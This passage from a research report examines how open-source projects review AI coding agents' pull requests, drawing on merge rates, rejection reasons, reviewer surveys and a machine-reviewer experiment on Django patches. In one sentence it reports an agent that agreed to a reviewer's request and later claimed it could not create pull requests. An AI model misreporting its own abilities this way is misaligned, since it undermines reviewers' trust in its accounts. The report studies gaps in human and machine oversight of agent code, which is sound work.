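Equally good agents can have different merge rates because they do different kinds of work. About 40% of Copilot's pull requests in AIDev's subset were bug fixes, compared with 20% of Codex's, according to the counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*. If projects merged 90% of documentation changes and 60% of bug fixes, whichever agent wrote them, an agent with 80 documentation changes and 20 fixes would have a merge rate of 84%. An equally good agent with 20 documentation changes and 80 fixes would have a rate of 66%.

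Popescu and colleagues point out that Copilot can open a draft pull request by itself, while Codex opens one only after a person approves. A bad attempt by Copilot therefore counts as a rejection, while the same attempt by Codex may never become public. In their sample, Codex and Claude Code had higher merge rates than people did, and Copilot and Devin had lower ones. These differences could reflect the approval step as much as the quality of the code.

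Results also vary by project and by who uses the agent. In the more popular projects, Copilot's merge rate was about 27 points below the human rate, though its merged changes took about as long to merge as human ones. Cynthia and colleagues compared core developers, who do most of a project's work, with occasional contributors. Projects accepted about 72% of agent pull requests from each group, but 85.8% of core developers' accepted changes went into the project's main branch, compared with 77.8% of occasional contributors'.

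Even in a perfectly matched comparison, whether a pull request was merged would be an imperfect measure of whether its code was correct. If the reviewer of the invoice fix doesn't know that the billing system stores a time of day, the project merges the incomplete fix and it counts as a success for the agent. If a colleague fixes the same bug first, the project closes a good patch and it counts as a failure. Matching by developer and project, as Watanabe and colleagues did, removes much of the confounding, but it doesn't solve this problem or correct for which tasks developers chose to hand over.

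### Corrections before merging

Watanabe and colleagues also found that 54.9% of the merged Claude Code pull requests had only one commit, so nobody had added a correction after the first submission. The other group's figure was 58.5%, and the difference could be due to chance. Of all the Claude Code pull requests, including the rejected ones, projects merged 46% as first submitted.

Later studies report figures higher than 54.9%, but they count different things. About three quarters of the merged pull requests in Cynthia and colleagues' sample had no changes from developers. Among 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read by hand, 79.1% showed neither feedback that led to a revision nor a reviewer's own commit. The 54.9% excludes any pull request with a later commit, even if the agent made it. The three-quarters figure excludes only those with commits by people, so a pull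 request that an agent revised five times at a reviewer's request still counts as unmodified.

The corrections themselves often resemble minor errors. Watanabe and colleagues classified them in the 214 merged pull requests that had any, and one pull request could fall into several groups:

| Kind of correction | Share of corrected pull requests |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
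| Restructuring | 27.1% |
| Style | 23.4% |
| Housekeeping, such as version numbers | 21.0% |
| Tests | 16.4% |

One developer removed unused imports. Another deleted an outdated installation note about optional dependencies, and a third changed a version from `3.0.0-alpha01` to `3.0.0-alpha02` because the agent had not. Some of the bug fixes were also small, such as making a failed file operation stop the program instead of only printing a warning.

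The combined corrections to a pull request were rarely tiny, though. At the median, they touched 94% as many lines as the first submission, and 121% in the group without Claude Code. A typical corrected pull request seems to have needed several small repairs, or a small repair and some larger work. Developers added features in 15.4% of cases. Cynthia and colleagues found that the typical edit was small when they looked only at commits that developers made themselves. Perhaps developers fix small things by hand and ask the agent for the rest.

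About 21% of merged Claude Code pull requests had a bug fixed after submission. This is probably the study's most useful number for estimating review burden, but it includes only bugs found before merging, and some of those may have been in code that people added later.

### Why projects reject pull requests

Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests and found that only 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, meaning that checks failed or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or having been opened as a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

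Agents may have caused more than a third of the rejections, because some rejections were unexplained. Agent failures would account for 53% of all rejections if the unexplained cases had the same mix of causes as the explained ones, and 69% if every unexplained case was a failure. Among the agents with more than ten rejections in the sample, the share of clear failures ranged from 24% for Devin to 68% for Cursor. Devin's share was low partly because many of its rejections had workflow reasons, and Cursor's is based on only 22 cases.

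Bug fixes might seem easier to judge, since a fix either works or doesn't. But Abujadallah and colleagues found no clear reason for 49.3% of the 306 rejected fixes they read. The most common known reasons were:

| Reason | Share of rejected fixes |
|---|---|
| Closed automatically after a period without activity | 17.3% |
| The agent crashed, became unreachable or produced an error | 7.5% |
| Builds or tests failed | 6.9% |
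| Another change replaced it | 5.9% |
| Wrong or incomplete fix | 5.6% |
| Wrong approach | 2.6% |

An automatic closure can hide a judgment about quality. A maintainer might open a 300-line fix, see that it will take an hour to check, and close the browser tab. The maintainer has in effect rejected the fix, but the recorded reason for the closure will be inactivity.

Minor errors probably cause few rejections. Even if a few bad lines caused every failed build, broken feature and wrong or incomplete fix in this sample, those cases would make up only about a quarter of the rejections with a known reason. A likely explanation is that a reviewer who finds a wrong boundary can ask for a one-character fix instead of rejecting the pull request. The problems caused by minor errors would then appear mostly in merged pull requests.

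Rejected fixes still take up reviewers' time. Those with a faulty implementation changed a median of 103 lines. Rejected fixes received a median of 1 to 4.5 comments, depending on the reason for rejection, compared with 2 for merged fixes. METR's blind review used a smaller sample, but it is more informative about quality than these closed public pull requests because maintainers had to give a reason for every rejection.

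### What reviewers object to

Most accepted pull requests attract no written objections. In the data that Cynthia and colleagues collected, 1,501 of the 6,819 accepted ones had any review comments. The researchers classified a sample of 340 comments:

| Subject of the comment | Core developers | Occasional contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Evolvability (how easy the code is to understand and change) | 52.8% | 59.3% |
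| Function (what the code does) | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| Questions and design discussion | 14.7% | 13.5% |

Reviews of human code have a similarly low share of functional comments, so the low share in reviews of agents' code isn't evidence that the code mostly works. According to Farrag's summary, another study found correctness was the most frequent of 12 themes in comments on agents' pull requests. The two results are compatible because that study split evolvability into separate themes, such as restructuring, documentation and style.

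These categories don't record how large a repair the reviewer wanted. One comment told the agent to use `GetIncludedPlatforms` instead of `GetAllPlatforms` throughout a file. The study cites it as a suggestion of a different approach, though the repair only swaps one name for another. For core developers, comments on function and evolvability add up to 78%, which is roughly the upper limit for the share of minor errors. Excluding suggestions of a different approach, which usually mean more work, lowers that limit to about 60%, and some functional faults also need long repairs. Perhaps half of the comments concern minor errors, but that is a guess, and a better estimate would require measuring the repairs.

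Reviewers seem to comment rarely on wrong boundaries and similar slips in logic. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports that logic errors made up 9% of the defects people reported in agents' code and 16% of those they reported in human code. Agents may make fewer of these errors, or reviewers may miss more of them, and the records can't show which. Reviewers' questions about the reasons for a change made up 17% of comments on agents' code and 31% of those on human code.

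Only someone who knows code outside the diff can spot a duplicate helper or a forgotten second query. Farrag measured how often reviewers use such knowledge, using 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests from December 2024 to September 2026. A program looked up each name in a comment and checked whether it belonged to existing code that the pull request hadn't changed. In one case, a reviewer pointed an agent to `async_evaluate_dataframe`, a function in a file the agent hadn't changed. The program found such references in 6.5% of comments, but it misses many. Comments on human pull requests followed much the same pattern, so there is no good evidence that agents need more of these pointers than people do.

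### CodeRabbit's comparison

The most quoted number about errors in AI-written pull requests comes from a vendor, CodeRabbit, which compared 470 open-source pull requests, 320 with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without. It found an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the AI group and 6.45 in the other, or about 1.7 times as many. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability problems were more than three times as common.

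CodeRabbit sells a product that finds such issues, so it benefits from a high count. It also sorted the issues by its own scheme, and the totals don't show how many of them a maintainer would have wanted fixed. Its average of more than six issues per human-written pull request suggests a low threshold for what counts as an issue, since most of the accepted pull requests in the study by Cynthia and colleagues had no review comments. In the projects that Zhong, Noei and colleagues studied, developers adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions.

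The counts are per pull request, not per line. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, Claude Code's pull requests added a median of 48 lines, against 24 for the matched ones. If the pull requests in CodeRabbit's AI group were also twice as long as those they were compared with, they had about 16% fewer issues per line. The extra issues would then come from AI writing more code rather than worse code, though reviewers would still have to deal with them.

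CodeRabbit's study assumed that pull requests without signs of AI were human work. Any hidden AI code in that group would have made the difference look smaller. The study is reasonable evidence that AI-assisted pull requests give a reviewer more to look at, but weak evidence about how often agents make mistakes, because the AI-assisted label also covers code that a person wrote with a little help.

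### How much discussion agents' code needs

People exchange 11.8% more comments per conversation when they review AI-generated code than when they review human code, according to Zhong, Noei and colleagues. The study covers 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code, from 300 projects, but only 6,519 of those conversations began with a person commenting on an agent's pull request. Conversations about human code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase is roughly one extra comment in every five conversations.

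The count also includes the agent's own replies, which the reviewer only has to read. An agent that always answers "Done" would raise the average without causing much work, so 11.8% is a poor estimate of the extra effort. Some replies are a nuisance, though. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request, and the agent agreed but later said that it couldn't create pull requests.

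Duma and colleagues separated comments that judge the code from comments that steer the agent, such as an instruction to fix a failed check. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, steering made up 25.9% of people's comments on agents' work and 1.6% of their comments on human work. People wrote about 66 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 79 per 100 human ones. Without steering and commands to other automatic tools, those numbers fall to 43 and 74. Reviewers therefore wrote less criticism of agents' changes, though the study didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the change.

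More recent data suggest that reviewers are giving each line of code less attention. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, followed open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI and to 46% for the others. Together, these figures suggest that people were writing about as many comments as before, on far more code. Less attention is a plausible explanation, but longer changes may also contain more routine code that needs no comment.

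### When no person reviews

Duma and colleagues found that 61.4% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's subset had no recorded review and about 23% had reviews only from AI. People took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

Agents are not necessarily the reason for the low rate of visible human review. In the projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones, counting unreviewed pull requests in both totals. Many open-source projects merge most changes without written review, whoever wrote them. A maintainer may also read a diff carefully and merge it without commenting, which looks the same in the data as not reading it.

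The AI projects in the study by Bodkin and colleagues review much more. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally, so it came from a few prolific people rather than from AI-written changes in general. The review rate fell below 30% for accounts that use automatic tools to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter.

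These changes also often lack a second reviewer. In the data from Cynthia and colleagues, the developer who gave the agent its task also merged the result in 6,337 of 6,819 accepted pull requests, or 93%. Others may have commented first, but in many cases the person who wrote the instruction was probably the only one to check the code. Someone who misunderstood the billing system when writing the request would probably still misunderstand it when reading the diff. Automatic checks didn't always make up for the missing review. Occasional contributors merged 19.1% of these changes without running any checks and another 20.0% with a failed result. For core developers, the figures were 11.2% and 16.5%.

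Merge times suggest that developers read little of the code on GitHub itself. Half of Codex's merged pull requests in the sample by Popescu and colleagues were merged within about 30 seconds of being opened. Nobody can review much code in that time, so the developers had either read it beforehand in Codex's own interface or not read it at all.

### What happens to the code afterwards

Errors that get past review may show up later, when somebody rewrites the faulty lines. Popescu and colleagues took 1,560 merged pull requests from each of five agents and 1,560 from people, and selected the first substantial commit in each. They checked the new lines after three days, one week and three weeks. After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had every new line intact, and the share was lower for every agent. Agents' code also had more churn, meaning a larger proportion of the lines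 in the affected files had changed.

The differences were statistically significant but small. For survival, the effect size was between 0.05 and 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every human commit lasted better than every agent commit. Because the measurement starts at the first commit, some of the rewriting may have happened during review, before the project merged anything.

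Churn is a rough guide to errors. Changing `<` to `<=` in the invoice function would count as one rewritten line, while reformatting the file might count as 200. Developers also rewrite correct code when they add features, and agents often work on new projects where everything changes quickly. Code with an error that nobody notices within three weeks counts as stable.

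## What developers and maintainers report

Public records don't show how much trouble a small error caused the reviewer who found it, or why a maintainer never looked at a pull request. Developers and maintainers can report both in surveys. The most familiar complaint about AI-written code, that it is almost right, comes from a survey.

### "Almost right, but not quite"

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked: "When using AI tools, which of the following problems or frustrations have you encountered?" Respondents could choose any number of answers:

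| Answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI solutions are almost right, but not quite | 66% |
| AI-generated code takes more time to debug | 45.2% |
| I don't use AI tools regularly | 23.5% |
| I've lost confidence in my own problem-solving | 20% |
| The code is hard to understand | 16.3% |
| Something else | 11.6% |
| No problems | 4% |

The question had 31,476 responses, from about 64% of the people who took the survey. Nearly a quarter of those who answered said they didn't use AI tools regularly. If none of them chose "almost right", about 86% of regular users did, so the 66% figure may understate how common the experience is.

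But the question doesn't measure how often the problem occurs or how long it takes to fix. A developer who met one faulty answer all year chooses the same option as one who corrects ten a day. An almost-right solution might need one changed character or a day of rewriting, so not all of these are minor errors in the sense used here.

Many of the complaints can't have been about agents, because only 31% of respondents used agents at work even occasionally, and 14% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use had reached 37% by April 2026. The respondents are also not a random sample of developers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that anyone can answer the survey and that Stack Overflow advertises it mostly on its own site and blog and to its mailing list.

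A year later, developers reported much more trust in AI output, probably mostly because the survey offered new answer options. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 87% of respondents had some level of trust, up from 31%. In 2025 respondents placed themselves on a scale from trust to distrust. In 2026 the most popular answer, at 48%, was that they trust the output when they can easily verify it, and a further 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks. Somebody who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could choose either answer without changing their mind. Only 6.6% said they trust AI for many tasks including important decisions.

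Developers can sensibly trust what is easy to verify if they can tell what that is. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment often couldn't, and they were usually confident when they missed a defect.

### Review as the bottleneck

LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...*, gives the main results:

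| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code | 82% |
| Pull requests have grown since the adoption of AI tools | 67% |
| Each developer opens at least 25% more pull requests | 50% |
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| Review cycles have slowed down | 38% |
| Very confident of understanding AI-generated changes as well as human ones | 26% |
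| Review cycles have sped up | 25% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider effects | 18% |

Many of the other 74% may still be fairly confident. Although most respondents said people still review the code by hand, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. This is more worrying for small errors, because a wrong boundary is a detail. Someone who reads the invoice fix for its intent will see that it correctly includes the end date and will approve it.

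Few respondents could have checked how many errors got through. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs track no review metrics.

This survey calls for caution because its sponsor, CodeRabbit, benefits if managers believe that people can't keep up. The same concern applies to a survey about agents in complex codebases, which the research firm Coleman Parkes ran for Undo, a company that works on AI tools for tracing the causes of software failures. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that, according to the survey, agents had sped up the writing of code and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Each survey therefore placed the bottleneck in its sponsor's line of business, which is review for CodeRabbit and debugging for Undo. They could both be right,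 because reviewing and debugging both depend on understanding code somebody else wrote, but neither survey is good evidence about which takes more time.

An earlier LeadDev survey had milder results. *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), published in April, reports that 29% of respondents said reviews take longer with AI, 24% said they take less time, and 47% saw no change. Among those who still require a person to review every line of AI code, 38% were spending more time on review than before. The difference between the April and November results doesn't show a trend, because "reviews with AI" could mean reviewing AI-written code or using AI as a reviewer.

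### Asking the reviewers

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey, and it has no sponsor with a product to sell. It surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who review code. The researchers, at the University of Saskatchewan, wrote to reviewers from the AIDev projects with at least 500 stars and to developers from 182 other established open-source projects, and advertised on LinkedIn. About half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 pull requests that they believed AI had largely written, and 78% had reviewed at least ten. The researchers found more than 3,300 public email addresses but received only 261 responses in total, so most of the people they wrote to probably didn't answer. Those who did may have had stronger opinions, or more bad experiences, than the rest.

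Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 78% of respondents had seen an increase in the number needing review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were at least a minor problem for 61% and a major one for 26%.

The study also asked how likely people would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automatic checks. Each person answered for a human-written change and then for an AI-written change of the same kind. These are the shares who said "likely" or "very likely":

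| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, has by far the largest gap. This makes sense because the claim "no behaviour has changed" is harder to check than to write, since a single altered condition anywhere in the diff makes it false. The caution also fits Goel and colleagues' finding that most of the code blocks that looked unneeded in agents' patches did change behaviour. The gaps at the bottom of the table are small mainly because reviewers want such changes explained whoever wrote them.

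The effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps. The human version always came first, which encourages people to rate the AI version lower, and the AI version's wording put more emphasis on a human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper limits.

### What reviewers look at first

Two thirds of the respondents want an AI-written pull request to pass its tests or automatic checks before they read it closely, and 57% want a clear description of its purpose. Evidence that a known person will maintain the code matters to 42%. About a fifth apply the same criteria whoever wrote the code, and 13% now review AI-written pull requests last.

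Rahman and colleagues also asked what makes people postpone or skip a review:

| Reason for putting off a review | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The description is vague or reads like generic AI text | 64.9% |
| The change is very large and not split into parts | 51.0% |
| It changes behaviour but has no tests | 51.0% |
| It touches unfamiliar code and gives no context | 46.4% |
| Checks failed and nobody tried to fix them | 39.7% |
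| The author hasn't answered earlier comments | 33.9% |

These answers help to explain the many pull requests on GitHub that projects close after a period without activity.

Putting off such pull requests is a reasonable way to use limited time, since noticing a vague description takes seconds and reading the code takes perhaps an hour. But these signs only help reviewers spot careless authors, and a careful author's change can still contain a small error. The incomplete invoice fix from the start of this report would show none of the signs, because it is one line long, clearly described and backed by a passing test. The signs may also become less useful as authors learn that reviewers dislike vague descriptions, because they can ask the agent for a specific one without understanding the change any better.

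Limiting the size of a change reduces how much reviewers have to read, whether or not its author was careful. One respondent no longer reviews broad AI-written refactorings in one pass and asks for smaller stages instead.

### What authors owe a reviewer

In their own words, respondents mostly asked for evidence that somebody had checked the change before submitting it. Of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer about how they communicate over AI-written pull requests, 60% mentioned tests, logs, local runs or similar evidence, 38% asked for the reasons behind the change, and 29% wanted a person who understands the code and will answer for it. One reviewer asks who read the generated code and whether they tested it.

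These reviewers want authors to read their own changes first, the step that seemed to remove most defects at Cisco before reviewers saw them. When the author skips it, that work passes to the reviewer. Rahman and colleagues call the result "reviewability debt", the burden on reviewers of a pull request that looks finished but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unsettled. They didn't measure this burden in hours, but one respondent felt that authors were treating the reviewer as "a human debugger to clean up after their bot". Another gave the example of a change that saves its author ten minutes and takes the reviewer an hour. The author could truthfully report saving time even though the project lost 50 minutes overall.

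Many respondents see review as an exchange in which they put in effort if the author has. Of 128 usable answers on this subject, 57% expressed some version of this view, and 45% said that code with little visible human work turns review into an audit. Some respondents have stopped writing long explanations on pull requests that look like raw AI output. One now answers low-effort submissions with a single checklist, which they consider fairer to the contributor and less tiring for reviewers. About 17% took the opposite view, that only the quality of the change matters, not who or what wrote it.

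Respondents were fairly patient with newcomers. If they suspected that a stranger's submission was AI-generated, 56% would ask the person to show that they understand it, and only 13% would close a pull request that looked like unedited AI output. The person's behavior during the review would change their minds. A professional response to first comments was highly influential for 82%, and good evidence of testing for 81%, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile.

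The survey also asked which team rule people would change. Of the 171 respondents who gave usable answers, a third wanted evidence suited to the kind of change, such as a rollback plan for a database change or a screen-reader check for an accessibility fix. About 18% wanted to control volume, for example by limiting how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open. Another 14% wanted rules to keep AI-written diffs narrow, the only one of these ideas aimed directly at over-editing.

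### New rules for AI-written changes

Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, so outright bans were the exception. Many also required human involvement (74%) or disclosure of AI use (51%).

Small errors don't seem to be the main reason for these policies. A study by Robles and German found that projects wanted to protect maintainers' limited attention, keep a person accountable, have real conversations during review, avoid quality and legal problems, and leave room for newcomers to learn. Minor errors fall under quality, but most of these reasons concern the volume of submissions and the lack of a person who can answer for them.

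Developers and maintainers report different reasons for new policies. One maintainer told Rahman and colleagues that spam and the length of pull requests had increased greatly, and that the projects they maintain had adopted a policy in response. One of Chen and Stratton's interviewees described a company that began to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-generated code because of errors serious enough to cause outages.

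CodeRabbit is more permissive with its own engineers. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company records the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review, a person has to review their changes until their record improves. The policy resembles the break-even rule for when reading a change is worthwhile, but the company also counts escaped defects, which is useful. The policy also advertises the company's product, and Gill gave no figures on how many errors it lets through.

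Rules can also keep out good contributions. According to Rahman and colleagues, Afroz and colleagues followed 294 projects and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Worse submissions could explain some of that fall, and stricter maintainers the rest. Closing pull requests aggressively was the most common countermeasure in a later set of 281 policies, although few of the reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey said they would do it. Perhaps projects under heavy pressure can't be as patient as individuals say they would be, or people give kinder answers in a survey than they would after reviewing a long queue of pull requests.

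### Developers who find the checking worthwhile

Most developers who use these tools think they benefit from them. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 70% of the 12,823 people who answered a question about agents agreed that agents had reduced the time they spent on specific tasks, and 69% said agents had made them more productive. More people answered than had said they used agents at work, so some were probably judging simpler tools. In the 2026 survey, 62% of all respondents and 71% of daily users had a positive view of AI, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). About three quarters rated AI as useful for implementation, and nearly as many for debugging and refactoring, as the training company Ardan Labs reports in *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

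These people may be taking the effort of checking into account by choosing work that is easy to check. The most common use of AI in development was generating code in familiar areas, at 67%, while only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. A developer who knows the billing system can see within seconds that the invoice fix ignores times of day. For that person, an almost-right answer may be a good starting point, and correcting it may well take less time than writing the code.

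In about a quarter of the substantive answers on communication in Rahman and colleagues' survey, reviewers reported little difference from human work, or even an improvement, when a trusted person took responsibility for the code. One respondent said that some experienced developers prepare their AI-assisted pull requests so well that the discussion is efficient.

Developers who like writing code with AI can be right even when reviewers are unhappy with the results, since the two are often different people. Respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey reported large gains for themselves, but only 17% agreed that agents had improved collaboration within their team, and 37% that agents had improved the quality of their code. Selection also partly explains the enthusiasm among daily users, because people who found the checking a waste of time would tend to use the tools less.

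### How far to trust the answers

Self-reports are least reliable about time. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so the 70% who report saving time may be mistaken. The 45% who find AI-generated code slower to debug didn't time themselves either, and someone who remembers one frustrating afternoon with an agent's bug may overestimate how long debugging usually takes.

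The percentage of people who say reviews have slowed is also easy to mistake for the amount they slowed. In Chen and Stratton's records, reviews took more than 50% longer after firms adopted agents, while 38% of LeadDev's respondents said that review cycles had slowed. The two figures don't conflict, because the first is an average change in time and the second is the share of people who noticed a slowdown. A manager couldn't use the second figure to work out how many reviewers to hire.

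People are probably more reliable about events they can count, such as whether they now receive more pull requests, than about their own diligence. The surveys agree with the company records on whether pull requests have increased. LeadDev's figure for manual review is 82%, but in one large sample of public data, people visibly took part in reviewing only 16% of agents' pull requests. Companies may well review more than open-source projects do, and some maintainers read without commenting. But "manually review" could also describe a quick look at the diff, and few people would admit in a survey that they approve code without reading it.

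Surveys are the best source on what people object to and what they say would make them open a pull request, since neither leaves much trace in the records. To learn how much work small errors cause, researchers could ask each reviewer what was wrong with the last agent-written change they approved or sent back, how many lines the repair took, and how long the fault took to find. They could then compare the answers with the project's log, which would also show how far reviewers misjudge their time.

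## How much checking machines can take over

Prompts and training that keep edits small, and feedback from static analysis, leave people with less to check. A machine reviewer (an AI system that comments on, approves or rejects code changes) could do some of the remaining checking. How much it can take over depends on how many errors it misses and how often it objects to code that is fine.

### How a machine reviewer works

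A machine reviewer starts with the diff and often a description of the task. The simplest kind reads nothing else. More capable ones, much like coding agents, also search the codebase for code that depends on the change, run the tests, and write small programs to check suspected errors.

On the invoice fix, a reviewer of this kind could open the billing code, see that each invoice has a time of day, and call the function with an invoice from 3 p.m. on the 31st. It could also find that the database query in another file still leaves out the last day. A reviewer that reads only the diff would probably miss both problems.

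The machine then either writes comments for a person, who decides whether to approve the change, or makes that decision itself. If the machine decides, an approved change can enter the shared code without anybody reading it, which saves more time but makes the machine's mistakes matter more.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A missed error is a faulty change that the reviewer accepts, and a false alarm is an objection to a sound change. A reviewer who rejected everything would miss no errors, so neither rate means much without the other.

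Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of faulty changes and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound ones, and a person needs ten minutes to look into each alarm. With these invented numbers, 1,000 changes would turn out like this:

| Faulty changes | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Human time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 80 | 60% | 17 minutes |
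| 50 | 30 | 20 | 95 | 24% | 42 minutes |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 99 | 6% | 175 minutes |

The reviewer is equally good in all three rows. When the coding agent improves, there are fewer errors and slightly more sound changes to flag by mistake, so most alarms are false. Looking into 105 alarms still takes far less time than reading 1,000 changes. But someone who gets 16 false alarms for every real one will probably start dismissing alarms without much thought, including the real ones.

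Developers ignore or reject much of what machine reviewers write. Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents* examined 1,000 reviews from May to July 2025 and found that people responded to 56% of the machine reviews and that 18% led to a change in the code. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 CodeRabbit comments and developers' replies, and found that developers rejected 56.3% of the comments. Developers also reject comments that are correct but redundant or outside the scope of the change, so these figures are not false alarm rates. More detailed instructions can make a model criticise correct code more, as Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*

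### Wrong patches that pass their tests

A machine reviewer is most useful if it catches errors that the tests miss. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this on 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and every patch had passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers used a stronger set of tests, SWE-ABS, to label each patch correct or wrong. They rechecked the labels and changed 11, which left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

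Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. They had the original request, the codebase and tools for running code, but no internet access and none of the tests that defined the right answer. Their instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

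| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
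| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Every model caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, though Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance. Almost all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort. At low effort, Opus sometimes answered without reasoning first. It accepted all 18 patches it reviewed this way, six of which were wrong.

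Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues calculate that one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong. If incoming patches are wrong at that rate, Opus at high effort would reduce the share of wrong patches among those accepted from 16.7% to 8.8%. That is a useful improvement for 12 cents and less than a minute of waiting. Human reviewers did roughly as well in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, finding about half of the bugs, although the tasks were too different for a proper comparison.

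False alarms were rare, but if only 1% of patches were wrong, Opus at high effort would still reject about ten correct patches for each wrong one it caught. This estimate is rough because the test included only 35 correct patches, so the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Some false alarms were also useful, since 18 of the 27 across all settings pointed to a real defect that the developers' official fix also had.

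In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. A person who read the feedback as well as the verdict could have caught some of the missed errors.

The reviewer may have been right to accept some of these patches. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 judge whether each request required the behaviour that the failing test checked. It judged that 6 of the 55 requests did, 32 did not, and most of the rest were unclear. Opus at medium or high effort accepted only one of the six patches that clearly broke a requirement. When the researchers left out the 32 disputed patches, high effort no longer had a statistically clear advantage for any model. The 45% figure therefore probably overstates how many errors a maintainer would care about. But the judgments came from one of the models under test, no person checked them, and six patches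 is a very small sample.

The patches were also for public code, and Opus could reproduce from memory about two thirds of the new lines in the official fixes when given only the request. This didn't make it a better reviewer, since at medium effort it accepted 64% of the wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole fix and 27% when it could reproduce only part. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the official fix, or those patches may have been harder to judge. Either way, the error rates could be quite different on a company's private code. Two of the researchers work on Trust My Bot, which uses a machine reviewer to check changes, though the results do little to promote it.

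### Showing the reviewer how the agent worked

A coding agent leaves a record of its messages, commands, test results and abandoned attempts, which a pull request usually omits. Luo and colleagues tested whether a machine reviewer finds more problems with this record than with the diff and codebase alone.

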